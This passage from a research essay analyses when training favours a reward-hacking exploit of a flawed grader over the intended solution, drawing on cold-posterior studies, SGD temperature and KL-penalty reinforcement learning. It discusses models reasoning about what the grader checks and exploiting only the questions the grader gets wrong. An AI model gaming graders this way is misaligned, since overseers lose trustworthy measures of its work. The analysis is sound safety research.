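This argument partly supports people who emphasise the prior, since p0 is the exploit's prior weight in reinforcement learning. They would only have to accept that a small prior delays the exploit by 1/p0, or perhaps 2/√p0, instead of the ln(1/p0) that Bayes' rule implies. The prior is then a stronger protection, at least while p0 stays small.

The probability p0 may not stay small in capable models. The calculation assumes the model finds the exploit by chance, but a model that can reason about its task might work out what the grader checks and deliberately look for a weakness. Barzdukas and colleagues cite reports of models reasoning about what would score best under the likely grading system, and *Physics of RL* notes that reasoning about reward has emerged in real training. A commenter on that post adds that such reasoning might help a model explore,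 even if it works badly at first. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 1% of its attempts and finds the exploit in 1% of those. Then p0 is one in 10,000, and the chance of seeing the exploit at least once in 100,000 attempts rises from 9.5% to more than 99.99%.

The other reply, mainly from people who expect the better fit to win, is that longer training makes up for a slow start. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in their idealised model, every behaviour that earns less than the maximum eventually fades away. In Geodesic's simulations, a model that started with a low probability of using the exploit learned honest work first, then turned sharply towards the exploit with more updates. When Geodesic simulated training on small random samples of attempts, outcomes varied more, and even starting points that looked safe with exact gradients sometimes led to the exploit.

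This is a strong reply when p0 is one in a million, because the model would try such an exploit about 100 times in a run of 100 million attempts. It is much weaker for an elaborate exploit. If the exploit from the break-even calculation, with its 1,000 extra bits, had a starting probability of 2^(−1,000), the multiplicative rule would bring it to one half after 693 units, while the plain policy gradient would need about 10^301. No run could find such an exploit by luck. The model would have to reach it by reasoning or through a series of simpler exploits that each earn a reward.

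## What cold posteriors say about the strength of the prior

The break-even calculation set the temperature to 1, so one nat of prior volume offset one nat of fit. But researchers who draw a network's parameters from a Bayesian posterior have often found that the network predicts better at a much lower temperature, sometimes a thousandth or less. At such temperatures, a prior that looks strong at T = 1 may do very little to stop training from preferring a better-fitting loophole to the intended solution.

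One way to lower the temperature is to raise the likelihood to the power 1/T and leave the prior alone. This gives a *tempered posterior*, in which

$$\ln(\text{posterior odds})=\ln\frac{V_E}{V_I}+\frac{n\,(L_I-L_E)}{T}.$$

The break-even point shrinks in proportion to T. For the exploit with 1,000 extra bits, which starts 693 nats behind, a flaw rate of 1% gives these figures:

| Temperature | Deficit, in nats of total loss | Break-even point (examples) | Flawed examples among them |
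|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,930 | 124,000 | 1,240 |
| 1 | 693 | 12,400 | 124 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 1,240 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 6.9 | 124 | about 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 12 | fewer than 1 |

In the chair example, each photograph with a hidden chair favoured the exploit by 4.6 nats. At T = 0.001 those 4.6 nats count as 4,600, so a single flawed example moves the log odds from −693 to about +3,900.

A *cold posterior* raises the prior density to the power 1/T as well, which might seem to restore the balance. It does so only in part, because prior volume depends both on how densely the starting distribution covers a region and on how large the region is. Suppose that the density p and the likelihood are roughly constant across each solution's region, and write G for the region's geometric size. Then

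$$\ln(\text{posterior odds})=\ln\frac{G_E}{G_I}+\frac{1}{T}\left[\ln\frac{p_E}{p_I}+n\,(L_I-L_E)\right].$$

Lowering T magnifies everything in the brackets but leaves the size term unchanged, so size matters less relative to fit. A Gaussian prior gives large weights a low density. If the exploit needs larger weights than the intended solution, this penalty keeps its full weight relative to fit in a cold posterior. If the exploit has less volume because it leaves less of the network idle, that disadvantage shrinks relative to fit. *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (Aitchison, 2020) shows that, with a Gaussian prior, a cold posterior is a tempered posterior with the prior variance multiplied by T.

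Cooling doesn't favour the exploit over a network that counts the chairs everywhere except on a memorised list of flawed labels. Both match every label, so both have zero loss at any temperature, and their relative probability depends only on prior volume. Picking one photograph out of 100 takes only 4.6 nats, so after a single flawed label the network with the list is still far more probable than the exploit. With an ideal code for the exceptions, the break-even point is about 12,400 examples at any temperature. If each exception takes 50 nats, 14 flawed labels are enough to reach it. Cooling does make networks that fail to fit the flawed labels much less probable.

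### The original experiments

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) named the *cold posterior effect*. They sampled networks by adding noise to gradient descent, with the temperature T setting the strength of the noise, and averaged the predictions of networks saved during the run.

The first network was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy and test loss both improved significantly below T = 1/10, and the advantage lasted down to T = 0.0001. The second network, a CNN-LSTM, classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. It did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. At those temperatures, the 693-nat deficit corresponds to between 7 and 139 nats of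 total loss, which the exploit could make up with between one and 25 flawed labels at a flaw rate of 1%.

Wenzel and colleagues interpret a temperature T below 1 as counting the data too many times. The posterior is the one Bayes' rule would give for a dataset with 1/T copies of every example and a correspondingly sharper prior. At T = 0.001, one careless label counts a thousand times. Several earlier papers had used low temperatures without drawing much attention to them, and at least one had done so because of a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

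Bayes' rule gives the best predictions on average if the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is exact. If cooling the posterior improves predictions, at least one of these conditions fails, and what that implies about exploits depends on which one.

### A bad prior

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. They drew weights for ResNet-20 from a standard Gaussian and ran the untrained networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A typical network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every photograph. Changing the variance of the Gaussian didn't remove the effect, and in a separate experiment the best temperature fell as the networks became deeper or wider.

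A prior like this puts every useful classifier at a disadvantage compared with networks that give nearly the same answer to everything. The chair-counter and the grader-matcher share that disadvantage, so it cancels in the odds between them. But cooling can't correct only the mistaken part of a prior, because the factor of 1/T that helps both solutions against useless networks also shrinks the chair-counter's lead over the grader-matcher.

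Evidence is mixed on whether a better prior reduces the cold posterior effect, as it should if a bad prior were the whole explanation. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which Vincent Fortuin and others gave neighbouring weights in an image filter correlated priors. This improved a ResNet's performance on CIFAR-10 but also made the cold posterior effect larger.

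*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) found that changing the standard deviation of a Gaussian prior for ResNet-20 had almost no effect on how confident the networks were after training on CIFAR-10, although it determined how confident they were before training. Confidence after training depended mostly on temperature. At T = 1, it stayed low for every standard deviation tested. At a cold temperature, trained networks could be 99% confident even when samples from the prior were only about 10% confident, the minimum with ten classes. Confidence isn't the same as a choice between two solutions, but this result is discouraging for anyone hoping to prevent exploits by adjusting the scale of the starting weights.

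### Altered copies of the training images

Engineers often train image networks on randomly flipped or cropped versions of each photograph, a practice called *data augmentation*. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, argue that this practice largely causes the cold posterior effect. They sampled with *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior and computes each gradient from the whole dataset. This method is much more accurate than the usual samplers, but their CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

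Without augmentation, the film-review network had its highest accuracy and likelihood at T = 1, where it also beat ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues then reran Wenzel and colleagues' code for CIFAR-10 with augmentation turned off, and the cold posterior effect disappeared. But augmentation can't explain the original film-review result, because that network never used it. The two teams used different samplers and different prior variances (1 in the original experiment and 1/40 in the later one), and either difference could explain why their film-review results differ.

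Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, work out why augmentation would matter. If each photograph has K altered versions and the sampler picks one at random at every step, over many steps it averages their losses instead of adding them. Each version counts only 1/K as much as a separate example, which amounts to a temperature of K on the enlarged dataset. Cooling to T = 1/K cancels this. When Kapoor and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best temperature did fall as the alterations became more varied. It was about 1 for simple flips and between 0.01 and 0.1 for crops, which have roughly 100 versions. For AugMix, which combines many kinds of distortion, it was 0.0001 or lower.

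This averaging doesn't weaken an exploit that works on every version of a photograph. A chair behind a table is still behind it in a mirror image. Over 100 versions, each counting a hundredth, a flawed label favours the exploit by 100 × 4.6/100 = 4.6 nats, the same as before. If engineers then cool to T = 1/100 to make up for the augmentation, that becomes 460 nats. Kapoor and colleagues warn that T = 1/K is the right correction only when the network's predictions on the different versions are independent.

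Nabarro and colleagues doubt that augmentation explains the cold posterior effect. They built augmentation into the model by averaging a network's predictions over the versions of an image before comparing them with the label, which gives each image one valid likelihood. On CIFAR-10 the effect persisted in all of these models except the one that performed worst, and the best result came at T = 0.001. They confirmed that the effect is small without augmentation, but they argue that a model with augmentation is probably closer to the truth because it predicts better, so its need for cooling still requires an explanation.

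### Errors in the approximation

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so cooling might be correcting for a poor approximation. Wenzel and colleagues thought this unlikely. They generated data from a network drawn from the prior, which guarantees that T = 1 is best on average, and their sampler did best at T = 1. On the real tasks, temperatures below 1 remained best for every batch size they tried.

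Other approximations behave very differently. The popular *mean-field variational inference* gives each parameter its own independent bell curve. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that in linear regression this method is typically too uncertain about inputs that resemble the training data, even when the prior and the likelihood are exactly right.

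Suppose a model multiplies each of P inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and that in the training data all P inputs are always equal. The data then determine only the sum of the weights. Suppose also that every weight has a prior variance of 1, and that the data reduce the exact variance along the one direction they inform from 1 to 0.01. Independent bell curves can't represent a distribution that is narrow in a diagonal direction and wide in all the others. Their best common variance, d, satisfies

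$$\frac{1}{d}=\frac{1}{P}\left(\frac{1}{0.01}+P-1\right).$$

For two inputs, d is about 0.02, twice the correct value. For 1,024 inputs it is 0.91, so the approximation is almost as uncertain as if it had seen no data. Cooling to temperature T multiplies d by T here, so with 1,024 inputs a temperature of about 0.011 gives the exact answer for new inputs of the same kind.

At its best temperature, 0.011, the cooled approximation reproduces the predictions of a learner at T = 1, for which the 693-nat deficit still counts in full. The low temperature is therefore not a reason to weigh evidence about 90 times as heavily relative to the prior. Odgers and colleagues also found that inputs unlike the training data usually needed higher temperatures, often above 1, so no single temperature reproduces the exact posterior everywhere.

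Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven approximate methods on three image datasets without augmentation. They tested each method with four priors on the weights (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) and temperatures from 1 to 10^−7. The results varied greatly between methods, but changing the prior within a method made little difference. Mean-field methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, and ensembles of networks that repel one another showed a weaker one.

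This is good evidence that the best temperature depends on the method as well as the model, but poor evidence that prior volume doesn't matter. All four priors are distributions over the weights of the same architecture, and the preference for simple functions comes largely from how an architecture turns weights into functions. Izmailov and colleagues drew a similar conclusion when three different priors gave their film-review network accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%.

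### Cleaner labels than the model expects

Another explanation is that Bayesian neural networks assume too much noise in the labels. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, tested this with *Gaussian process regression*, a method that puts a prior directly on functions and allows exact inference. They generated 100 data points with a noise level of 0.1. When the model assumed a noise level of 1, it predicted best at a temperature below 1. The best temperature was 1 when the assumed level was correct, and above 1 when it was 0.01.

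The usual likelihood for classification has no setting for label noise. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate a possible consequence with 100 classes, where every set of class probabilities is equally likely beforehand. One label then raises the expected probability of the recorded class only to 2/101, or about 2%. At T = 0.01 the label counts as 100 observations and raises it to 50.5%. A real network's prior isn't uniform over class probabilities, but the example shows how a Bayesian classifier could remain doubtful about labels that are almost certainly right.

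If this is the cause, some of the intended solution's protection at T = 1 comes from the mistaken assumption that the labels are noisy. A learner that makes this assumption will tolerate a solution that disagrees with a few labels, which a learner that correctly expects clean labels has less reason to do.

Kapoor and colleagues found a way to build in the assumption that labels are clean without cooling the posterior. They changed the model to favour confident predictions on the training images, but not any particular class. On CIFAR-10, the standard model did best at T = 0.001, while the changed model did about equally well at every temperature, including T = 1. Marek and colleagues point out that the practical version of this method also alters the likelihood. They developed a similar prior, *DirClip*, that works with the ordinary likelihood and nearly matched a cold posterior's performance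 at T = 1.

The two remedies affect an exploit very differently. The chair-counter and the grader-matcher are both 99% sure of their answers. A prior that favours confidence in any class favours them equally, so it cancels in the odds, and a flawed label is still worth 4.6 nats. The prior also pushes networks towards greater certainty, which makes each flawed label count for more. If each solution were 99.9999% confident, a flawed label would be worth 13.8 nats, and the exploit with 1,000 extra bits would need about 50 of them to become equally probable, compared with one at T = 0.001. A designer who cares about exploits therefore has a reason to prefer the confident prior, even though both methods score about the same on ordinary tests.

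### Labels that several people agreed on

Aitchison argues that benchmark labels are so clean because people select them. The makers of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, included an image only when several workers agreed on its label. Suppose S people label every image independently, and the dataset keeps only the images on which they all agree. If a network predicts that one labeller will say "cat" with probability p, the probability that all S say "cat" is p^S. The correct likelihood for a label in the dataset is therefore the ordinary one raised to the power S, as in a tempered posterior with T = 1/S.

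This match is only approximate, because a complete model would also use the images the labellers disagreed on, which the published datasets leave out. In simulations with known labellers, the best temperature fell as S rose but didn't equal 1/S exactly. When Aitchison included the rejected images and used the full likelihood, T = 1 was best again.

To test the theory on real data, Aitchison used Galaxy Zoo 2, in which around 50 volunteers classified each galaxy picture. One dataset contained 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and the other contained the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. Lowering the temperature cut the test error by about two thirds on the second dataset, but by only about 20% on the first. The improvement on the random galaxies suggests that selection isn't the only cause.

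A further experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people. Cooling greatly helped a network trained on one label per image, but helped far less when the network was trained on all the labels. Fifty labels make the likelihood about 50 times as strong, so the extra labels had already provided most of the benefit of cooling.

If this is why cooling works, then a temperature of 1/7 is appropriate for labels on which seven people agreed, provided that their mistakes are independent. If each person is independently wrong 1% of the time, all seven are wrong on about one image in 10^14, so such mistakes almost never survive the selection. But seven hasty graders who all overlook chairs behind tables will agree on the wrong count, and the photograph will stay in the dataset. Requiring agreement removes random errors but keeps the systematic ones that an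 exploit can use. At T = 1/7, the exploit needs only 18 such labels to break even instead of 124.

### When the labels are wrong

In the experiment most relevant to loopholes, Aitchison replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. This reduced the benefit of cooling, and with enough noise, temperatures close to 1 gave better results than cold ones. Kapoor and colleagues also found that different amounts of label noise required different temperatures.

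The break-even arithmetic suggests why. At T = 1, the extra loss from hedging against random errors is slightly smaller than the prior penalty for memorising them. At T = 0.5, the extra loss counts double but the prior penalty stays the same, so the posterior gives more weight to a network that memorises the errors. The proof that random errors can't favour a rival solution also depends on T = 1, because it requires the likelihood ratios to average to 1, and raising them to a power above 1 increases their average.

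Cooling therefore makes sense when the labels are trustworthy. A loophole means that some labels are untrustworthy, so results from clean benchmarks don't justify using a cold posterior with a grader that designers suspect of making mistakes. A warm posterior might work better. At T = 10, the exploit needs 1,240 flawed examples to break even instead of 124, but every useful pattern would also need ten times as much evidence to overcome the same prior deficit.

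A network that memorises random errors predicts new labels badly, so those errors show up on test data, but systematic errors may not. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, shows that a wrong prior or likelihood produces a cold posterior effect only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits, meaning that it fails to capture patterns in the data. A learner whose prior keeps it on the intended solution underfits in this sense, because it misses the pattern in the grader's mistakes.

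Suppose the designers have 10,000 photographs with a flaw rate of 1%. The exploit fits better by 560 nats, which is less than its prior deficit of 693 nats. The posterior therefore strongly favors counting all the chairs at T = 1, but it favors the exploit at any temperature below about 0.81. If the designers choose the temperature by testing on more photographs marked by the same grader, cooling the posterior will cut the average loss from 0.056 nats to nearly zero. This would look like a typical cold posterior effect, but the whole improvement would come from copying the grader's oversights. To notice the problem, the designers would need test photographs in which someone had counted the chairs carefully.

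### The best temperature and the actual one

Wenzel and colleagues regard any temperature T other than 1 as a departure from Bayes' rule. Zhang argues that a tempered posterior is a valid Bayesian posterior for a different combination of prior and likelihood, so changing T changes the assumptions. On either view, the experiments measure which temperature gives the best predictions, and that depends partly on the test. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy on ordinary film reviews, while lower temperatures made image networks more robust to noise in the test images.

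None of these experiments included an exploit that competed with an intended solution, so the figures for the 693-nat deficit are calculated, not observed. The researchers also set the temperature themselves in every experiment, by adjusting the noise in a sampler or the weight of a term in the loss. In ordinary training, engineers choose a learning rate, a batch size and a stopping time, and the temperature these choices produce need not be the one that predicts best. For example, a network that predicts best at T = 1 could be trained by a process that behaves as if T were 0.001.

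## What temperature real training runs at

Ordinary training has no temperature setting, but the noise in *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) plays a similar role. SGD estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, and the errors in these estimates shift the parameters randomly. These shifts push a network out of a tiny region more easily than a large one, so more noise gives volume more weight relative to fit.

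### Batch noise as heat

Langevin dynamics follows the exact gradient and adds Gaussian noise to each step. To visit parameters with probability proportional to e^(−L/τ), where L is the average loss per example, a step with learning rate ε has to add noise with variance 2ετ to every parameter. SGD gets its noise from the batch instead. If the gradients of single examples have variance v in each parameter, their average over B examples has variance v/B, and the step multiplies this by ε². The two kinds of noise are equally strong when

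$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 v}{B}=2\varepsilon\tau,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau=\frac{\varepsilon v}{2B}.$$

A Bayesian posterior for n examples weights parameters by e^(−nL), which corresponds to τ = 1/n. If we scale temperature so that T = 1 is Bayes' rule, SGD runs at T = nτ, which equals (v/2)(εn/B). Smith and Le call εn/B the *noise scale*. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, multiplies the noise scale by 1/(1 − m), which is ten at their setting of m = 0.9.

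Putting T = nτ into the posterior odds removes n:

$$\ln(\text{posterior odds})=\ln\frac{V_E}{V_I}+\frac{L_I-L_E}{\tau}.$$

(SGD has no built-in preference for the starting distribution, so V here is the size of the region, unless engineers also penalise large weights.)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the batch size is 100 and v is 0.2. Then τ is 0.0001, and fit counts as much as it would for a Bayesian learner with 10,000 examples, however many photographs the designers have collected. At a flaw rate of 1%, the exploit with 1,000 extra bits gains 560 nats from its better fit, which is less than its deficit of 693. Doubling the batch size would raise the gain to 1,120 nats and put the exploit ahead. The argument that enough data will outweigh any prior therefore also has to assume that τ falls as the dataset grows.

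It may well fall in practice. Smith and Le trained a small network on handwritten digits and found that test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. This best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate and, above about 20,000 images, to dataset size. Retuning the batch size this way keeps T roughly constant, so additional data count in full.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out the distribution that SGD settles into near a single minimum. If the loss there is a quadratic bowl, the distribution is Gaussian. For one parameter with curvature h its variance is εv/(2Bh), whereas the posterior's is 1/(nh). The learning rate that matches the posterior best is

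$$\varepsilon^{*}=\frac{2B}{n\,\bar v},$$

where v̄ is the gradient variance averaged over all parameters. With a million photographs, a batch size of 100 and a variance of 0.2, ε* is 0.001. A learning rate of 0.1 would make training a hundred times hotter than Bayes' rule.

### Why one temperature is not enough

The match with Langevin dynamics is only approximate because real gradient noise is uneven. Mandt and colleagues describe it as a "matrix-valued temperature".

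When a model's probabilities match those of its labels, the gradient variance in each direction equals the curvature. If two directions have curvatures 1 and 100, the posterior variance is 100 times smaller along the steeper one. SGD spreads equally far along both, because the steeper direction also has 100 times the gradient variance. An exploit that needs many parameters set precisely will therefore face a higher effective temperature in those parameters, and SGD will disfavour it more than a Bayesian learner would.

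The variation in noise from place to place has the opposite effect. With yes-or-no labels, the gradient on one example is proportional to the label minus the predicted probability. An exploit that predicts every label, including the wrong ones, makes this difference almost zero. At a flaw rate of 1%, the difference for a well-hedged chair-counter still has a variance of about 0.01, because it mispredicts the flawed labels. Noise therefore keeps pushing a network away from the intended solution but hardly disturbs one that has settled on the exploit.

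Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, reach a compatible result without assuming that training settles into any stationary distribution. They show that finite steps and batch noise act, to first order, like an extra term in the loss:

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_B\rVert^2,$$

where g_B is the gradient on one batch. In their example, a network's gradients grew when the learning rate dropped partway through training, as they should if a high learning rate had been holding them down. The term should favour the exploit, whose gradients vanish, over an intended solution that still disagrees with some labels. Nobody has measured whether this outweighs the extra heat in steep directions.

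### Measuring the temperature

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, estimated the temperature from trained networks instead of calculating it from the noise. Their hypothesis is that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises

$$F=U-\tau S,$$

where U is the average training loss and S is the entropy of the weights, a measure of how widely they wander. Entropy behaves like the logarithm of volume. A solution with 693 nats less of it would need an average loss lower by 693τ to compensate.

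They trained a four-layer image network on CIFAR-10 at 28 learning rates, for 1.6 million steps each. They kept the weights on a sphere of fixed radius, because changing the length of the weight vector in a network with normalisation layers alters the effective learning rate. To estimate entropy, they took 1,000 weight vectors from a run, linked each to its 50 nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links. The temperature is the slope dU/dS, the extra loss per extra nat of entropy as the learning rate rises.

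A narrow version of the network, with eight channels, was *under-parameterised*, meaning it couldn't fit every training example. Its loss and entropy levelled off at values that rose with the learning rate. Its temperature was positive throughout and rose smoothly. A version with 64 channels was *over-parameterised*, or close to it. At moderate learning rates it behaved like the narrow one, but at low rates its loss and entropy kept falling and its temperature fell towards zero.

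Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient noise. When a network fits every example, each example's gradient vanishes along with the average, so the noise vanishes too. In an under-parameterised network, the examples' gradients always point in different directions, so some noise remains.

The method picks the temperature that makes the free energy lowest at each learning rate, so the minimum is weak evidence. Better evidence is that such a temperature exists over a wide range of learning rates and rises steadily with them. But the entropy is calculated from the movement of a single run, so it measures only the room around the solution where that run settled. The same temperature might not apply to competition between two separate solutions. The experiments also used only plain SGD and small image networks.

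*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, a follow-up by Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), added *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In a fully normalised network, the length of the weight vector doesn't affect the output, so weight decay can't penalise an exploit for needing large weights. It does shorten the vector, so each step turns it further and the temperature rises. With constant gradient noise, the temperature is proportional to the square root of learning rate times weight decay, so halving the learning rate lowers the temperature by only about 30%. In a network with 43,692 parameters, a prediction of how entropy responds to learning rate and weight decay was accurate to within about 3%. When the noise is uneven, however, the quantity that acts as energy is no longer the training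 loss, and nobody has a general formula for it.

### When the temperature is near zero

At a τ of one in a million, a fit advantage of 0.0007 nats per example is enough to offset a 693-nat deficit. At one in a billion, 0.0000007 nats is enough. If training reaches zero temperature, any strictly better fit outweighs any finite difference in volume.

Zero temperature also removes the noise that could carry a network over a ridge in the loss, so the exploit's better fit matters only if training can reach the exploit along a path where the loss keeps falling.

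Fine-tuning a large pretrained model on a small set of human-graded answers is a typical over-parameterised case. A model that reaches zero loss has either learned the grader's habits or memorised the exceptions. As with cold posteriors, which of the two happens depends on prior volume, or on which one training reaches first.

### Learning-rate decay and single-pass training

Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which cools it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, studied this in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They picture its loss as a river in a steep valley. The model bounces quickly between the valley walls while drifting slowly downstream. After 9,000 steps, including a warm-up, they lowered the learning rate over the last 1,000 steps to various final values ε. For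 larger values, the final loss followed

$$L\approx 3.145+110\,\varepsilon .$$

At the full learning rate of 0.0006, the bouncing raised the loss by about 0.066 nats per token. The loss was lowest at a final learning rate of about 0.00005. It was higher at lower final rates because the model cooled too fast to settle.

These figures give a rough estimate of the temperature. Liu and colleagues infer about five million steep directions, so at the full rate each contributes around 1.3 × 10^−8 nats. In thermal equilibrium each direction contributes half the temperature, so τ is about 2.6 × 10^−8. The run processed 4.9 billion tokens, so T = nτ is about 130, much hotter than the T = 1 of Bayes' rule. At that temperature, the exploit with 1,000 extra bits would need about 6,100 flawed tokens in the run to break even, compared with 35 at T = 1. Lowering the rate to its best final value reduces T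 to about 11 and the number of flawed tokens needed to about 430.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. It treats the optimiser Adam as a simpler method without momentum, and it assumes that the two solutions are in equilibrium with each other, which a run of 10,000 steps may not come close to reaching. Liu and colleagues also assume that the slow drift hardly advances during the short final decay. If so, late cooling settles the model deeper into the valley it is already in, and the hotter phase before it mostly determines whether the model ends up with the exploit or the intended solution.

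Large language models see much of their pretraining text only once. A model that sees each example once can't reduce its gradient noise by memorising examples, so single-pass training should resemble the under-parameterised case, where the temperature stays above zero. At a constant learning rate, τ stays constant while n grows, so T rises with every batch. In effect, the model stops accumulating evidence and relies on roughly the last 1/τ examples. T would stay constant only if the learning rate fell in proportion to 1/n. The best decay schedule in Liu and colleagues' simplified model falls at this rate in the long run. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) notes that a network in training is not in equilibrium, so any single temperature is an approximation.

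### The penalty for leaving the initial policy

In reinforcement learning, engineers often set a temperature directly, as the size of a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀. For each question, training looks for the policy π over answers y that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy, and β is its price. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. The probabilities have to add up to one, so add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

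$$r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0 .$$

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that doesn't depend on y into a constant Z, gives

$$\pi^{*}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule. The initial policy is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and β is the temperature. They show that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from the posterior.

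If each behaviour has a fixed average reward, the exploit breaks even when

$$r_E-r_I=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(I)}{\pi_0(E)} .$$

The optimal policy doesn't depend on the number of training examples. The penalty applies to every answer, so the prior's influence doesn't fade with more data, and longer training only brings the policy closer to the same optimum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward gap can't exceed 1, so each β also limits how strongly the prior can disfavor an exploit before training can no longer overcome it.

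| β | Reward gap needed at odds of a million to one against | Longest odds a gap of 1 can overcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 4.9 × 10^8 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 2.7 × 10^43 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 10^434 to 1 |

Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, and an exploit with million-to-one odds against it before training earns 1. At β = 0.04, the best policy uses the exploit about once in 6,700 answers. At β = 0.01, it uses the exploit 99.8% of the time. The two are equally likely at a β of about 0.014.

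A low flaw rate offers less protection than it might seem to, because the optimum is separate for each question. A model that can tell which questions the grader gets wrong can use the exploit only on those. If the exploit earns 1 on such a question and honest work earns 0, a β of 0.05 turns odds of a million to one against the exploit into 485 to one in favour. Where both earn the same, the odds don't change. The flaw rate matters if the model can't tell the questions apart and has to use one behaviour for all of them.

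### The penalties in use

Recent values of β lie on both sides of these break-even points. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value for training on automatically checked answers and treats β = 1 as a stress test. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) used 0.1 for almost all its applications and 0.01 for algorithm engineering. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) adjusted β between 0.02 and 0.15 to keep the divergence near a target of 0.03. If that target applies to whole answers and training meets it, an exploit that starts in one in a million answers could rise to only about 0.4% of answers.

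Other runs use a much smaller penalty, or none. *AGPO* (2026) compared penalties of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was 77.2% with no penalty and 76.3% with the largest, and the paper recommends zero. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small model to write database queries. Its accuracy was about 2% better with a penalty that started at 0.005 and fell to zero after 80 steps than with no penalty. Neither comparison was designed to test an exploit, so the results are a poor guide to how large a penalty a flawed grader requires.

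The stated value of β can also mislead. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) points out that only the ratio of the penalty to the scale of the reward matters. When GRPO divides rewards by a standard deviation of 0.1, a β of 0.04 acts like 0.004. Some engineers periodically replace the initial policy in the penalty with the current one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, if every round reaches its optimum, round i ends at the policy that a penalty of β/i would give. Five rounds at 0.05 therefore end where a single run at 0.01 would, and the reward gap that a million-to-one exploit needs falls from 0.69 to 0.14.

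*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers the initial policy could produce. An exploit that scores strictly higher than honest work then displaces it, however rare the exploit was at the start. Among answers with equal rewards, the initial policy still sets the proportions, so an exploit that only ties with honest work keeps its initial odds relative to that work.

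That protection may not hold in a real network. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a model can easily learn to give one valid answer every time but can't easily reproduce the full spread of valid answers in the right proportions, so a small β tends to collapse the model onto a few of them. A crude exploit, such as one word that the grader always rewards, would be especially easy to collapse onto.

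With no penalty, the prior matters mainly because it sets the starting odds. In an idealised model of training, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the log odds between two outcomes change linearly with training time. Under the multiplicative update, the policy after training time t is proportional to π₀e^(tr), which is the penalised optimum with β = 1/t. Stopping at t = 20 is equivalent to a β of 0.05, and stopping at t = 100 to a β of 0.01. Under the plain policy gradient, a rare exploit grows much more slowly at first.

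*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports a similar equivalence in practice, with explicit penalties often making little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance. It also cites a finding that, at the same distance, the penalty raised the reward that training optimised but not the true reward. Designers can therefore drop the penalty and keep much of its effect by stopping early, but each further round of training lowers the temperature again.

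## Experiments that vary how likely the exploit is at the start

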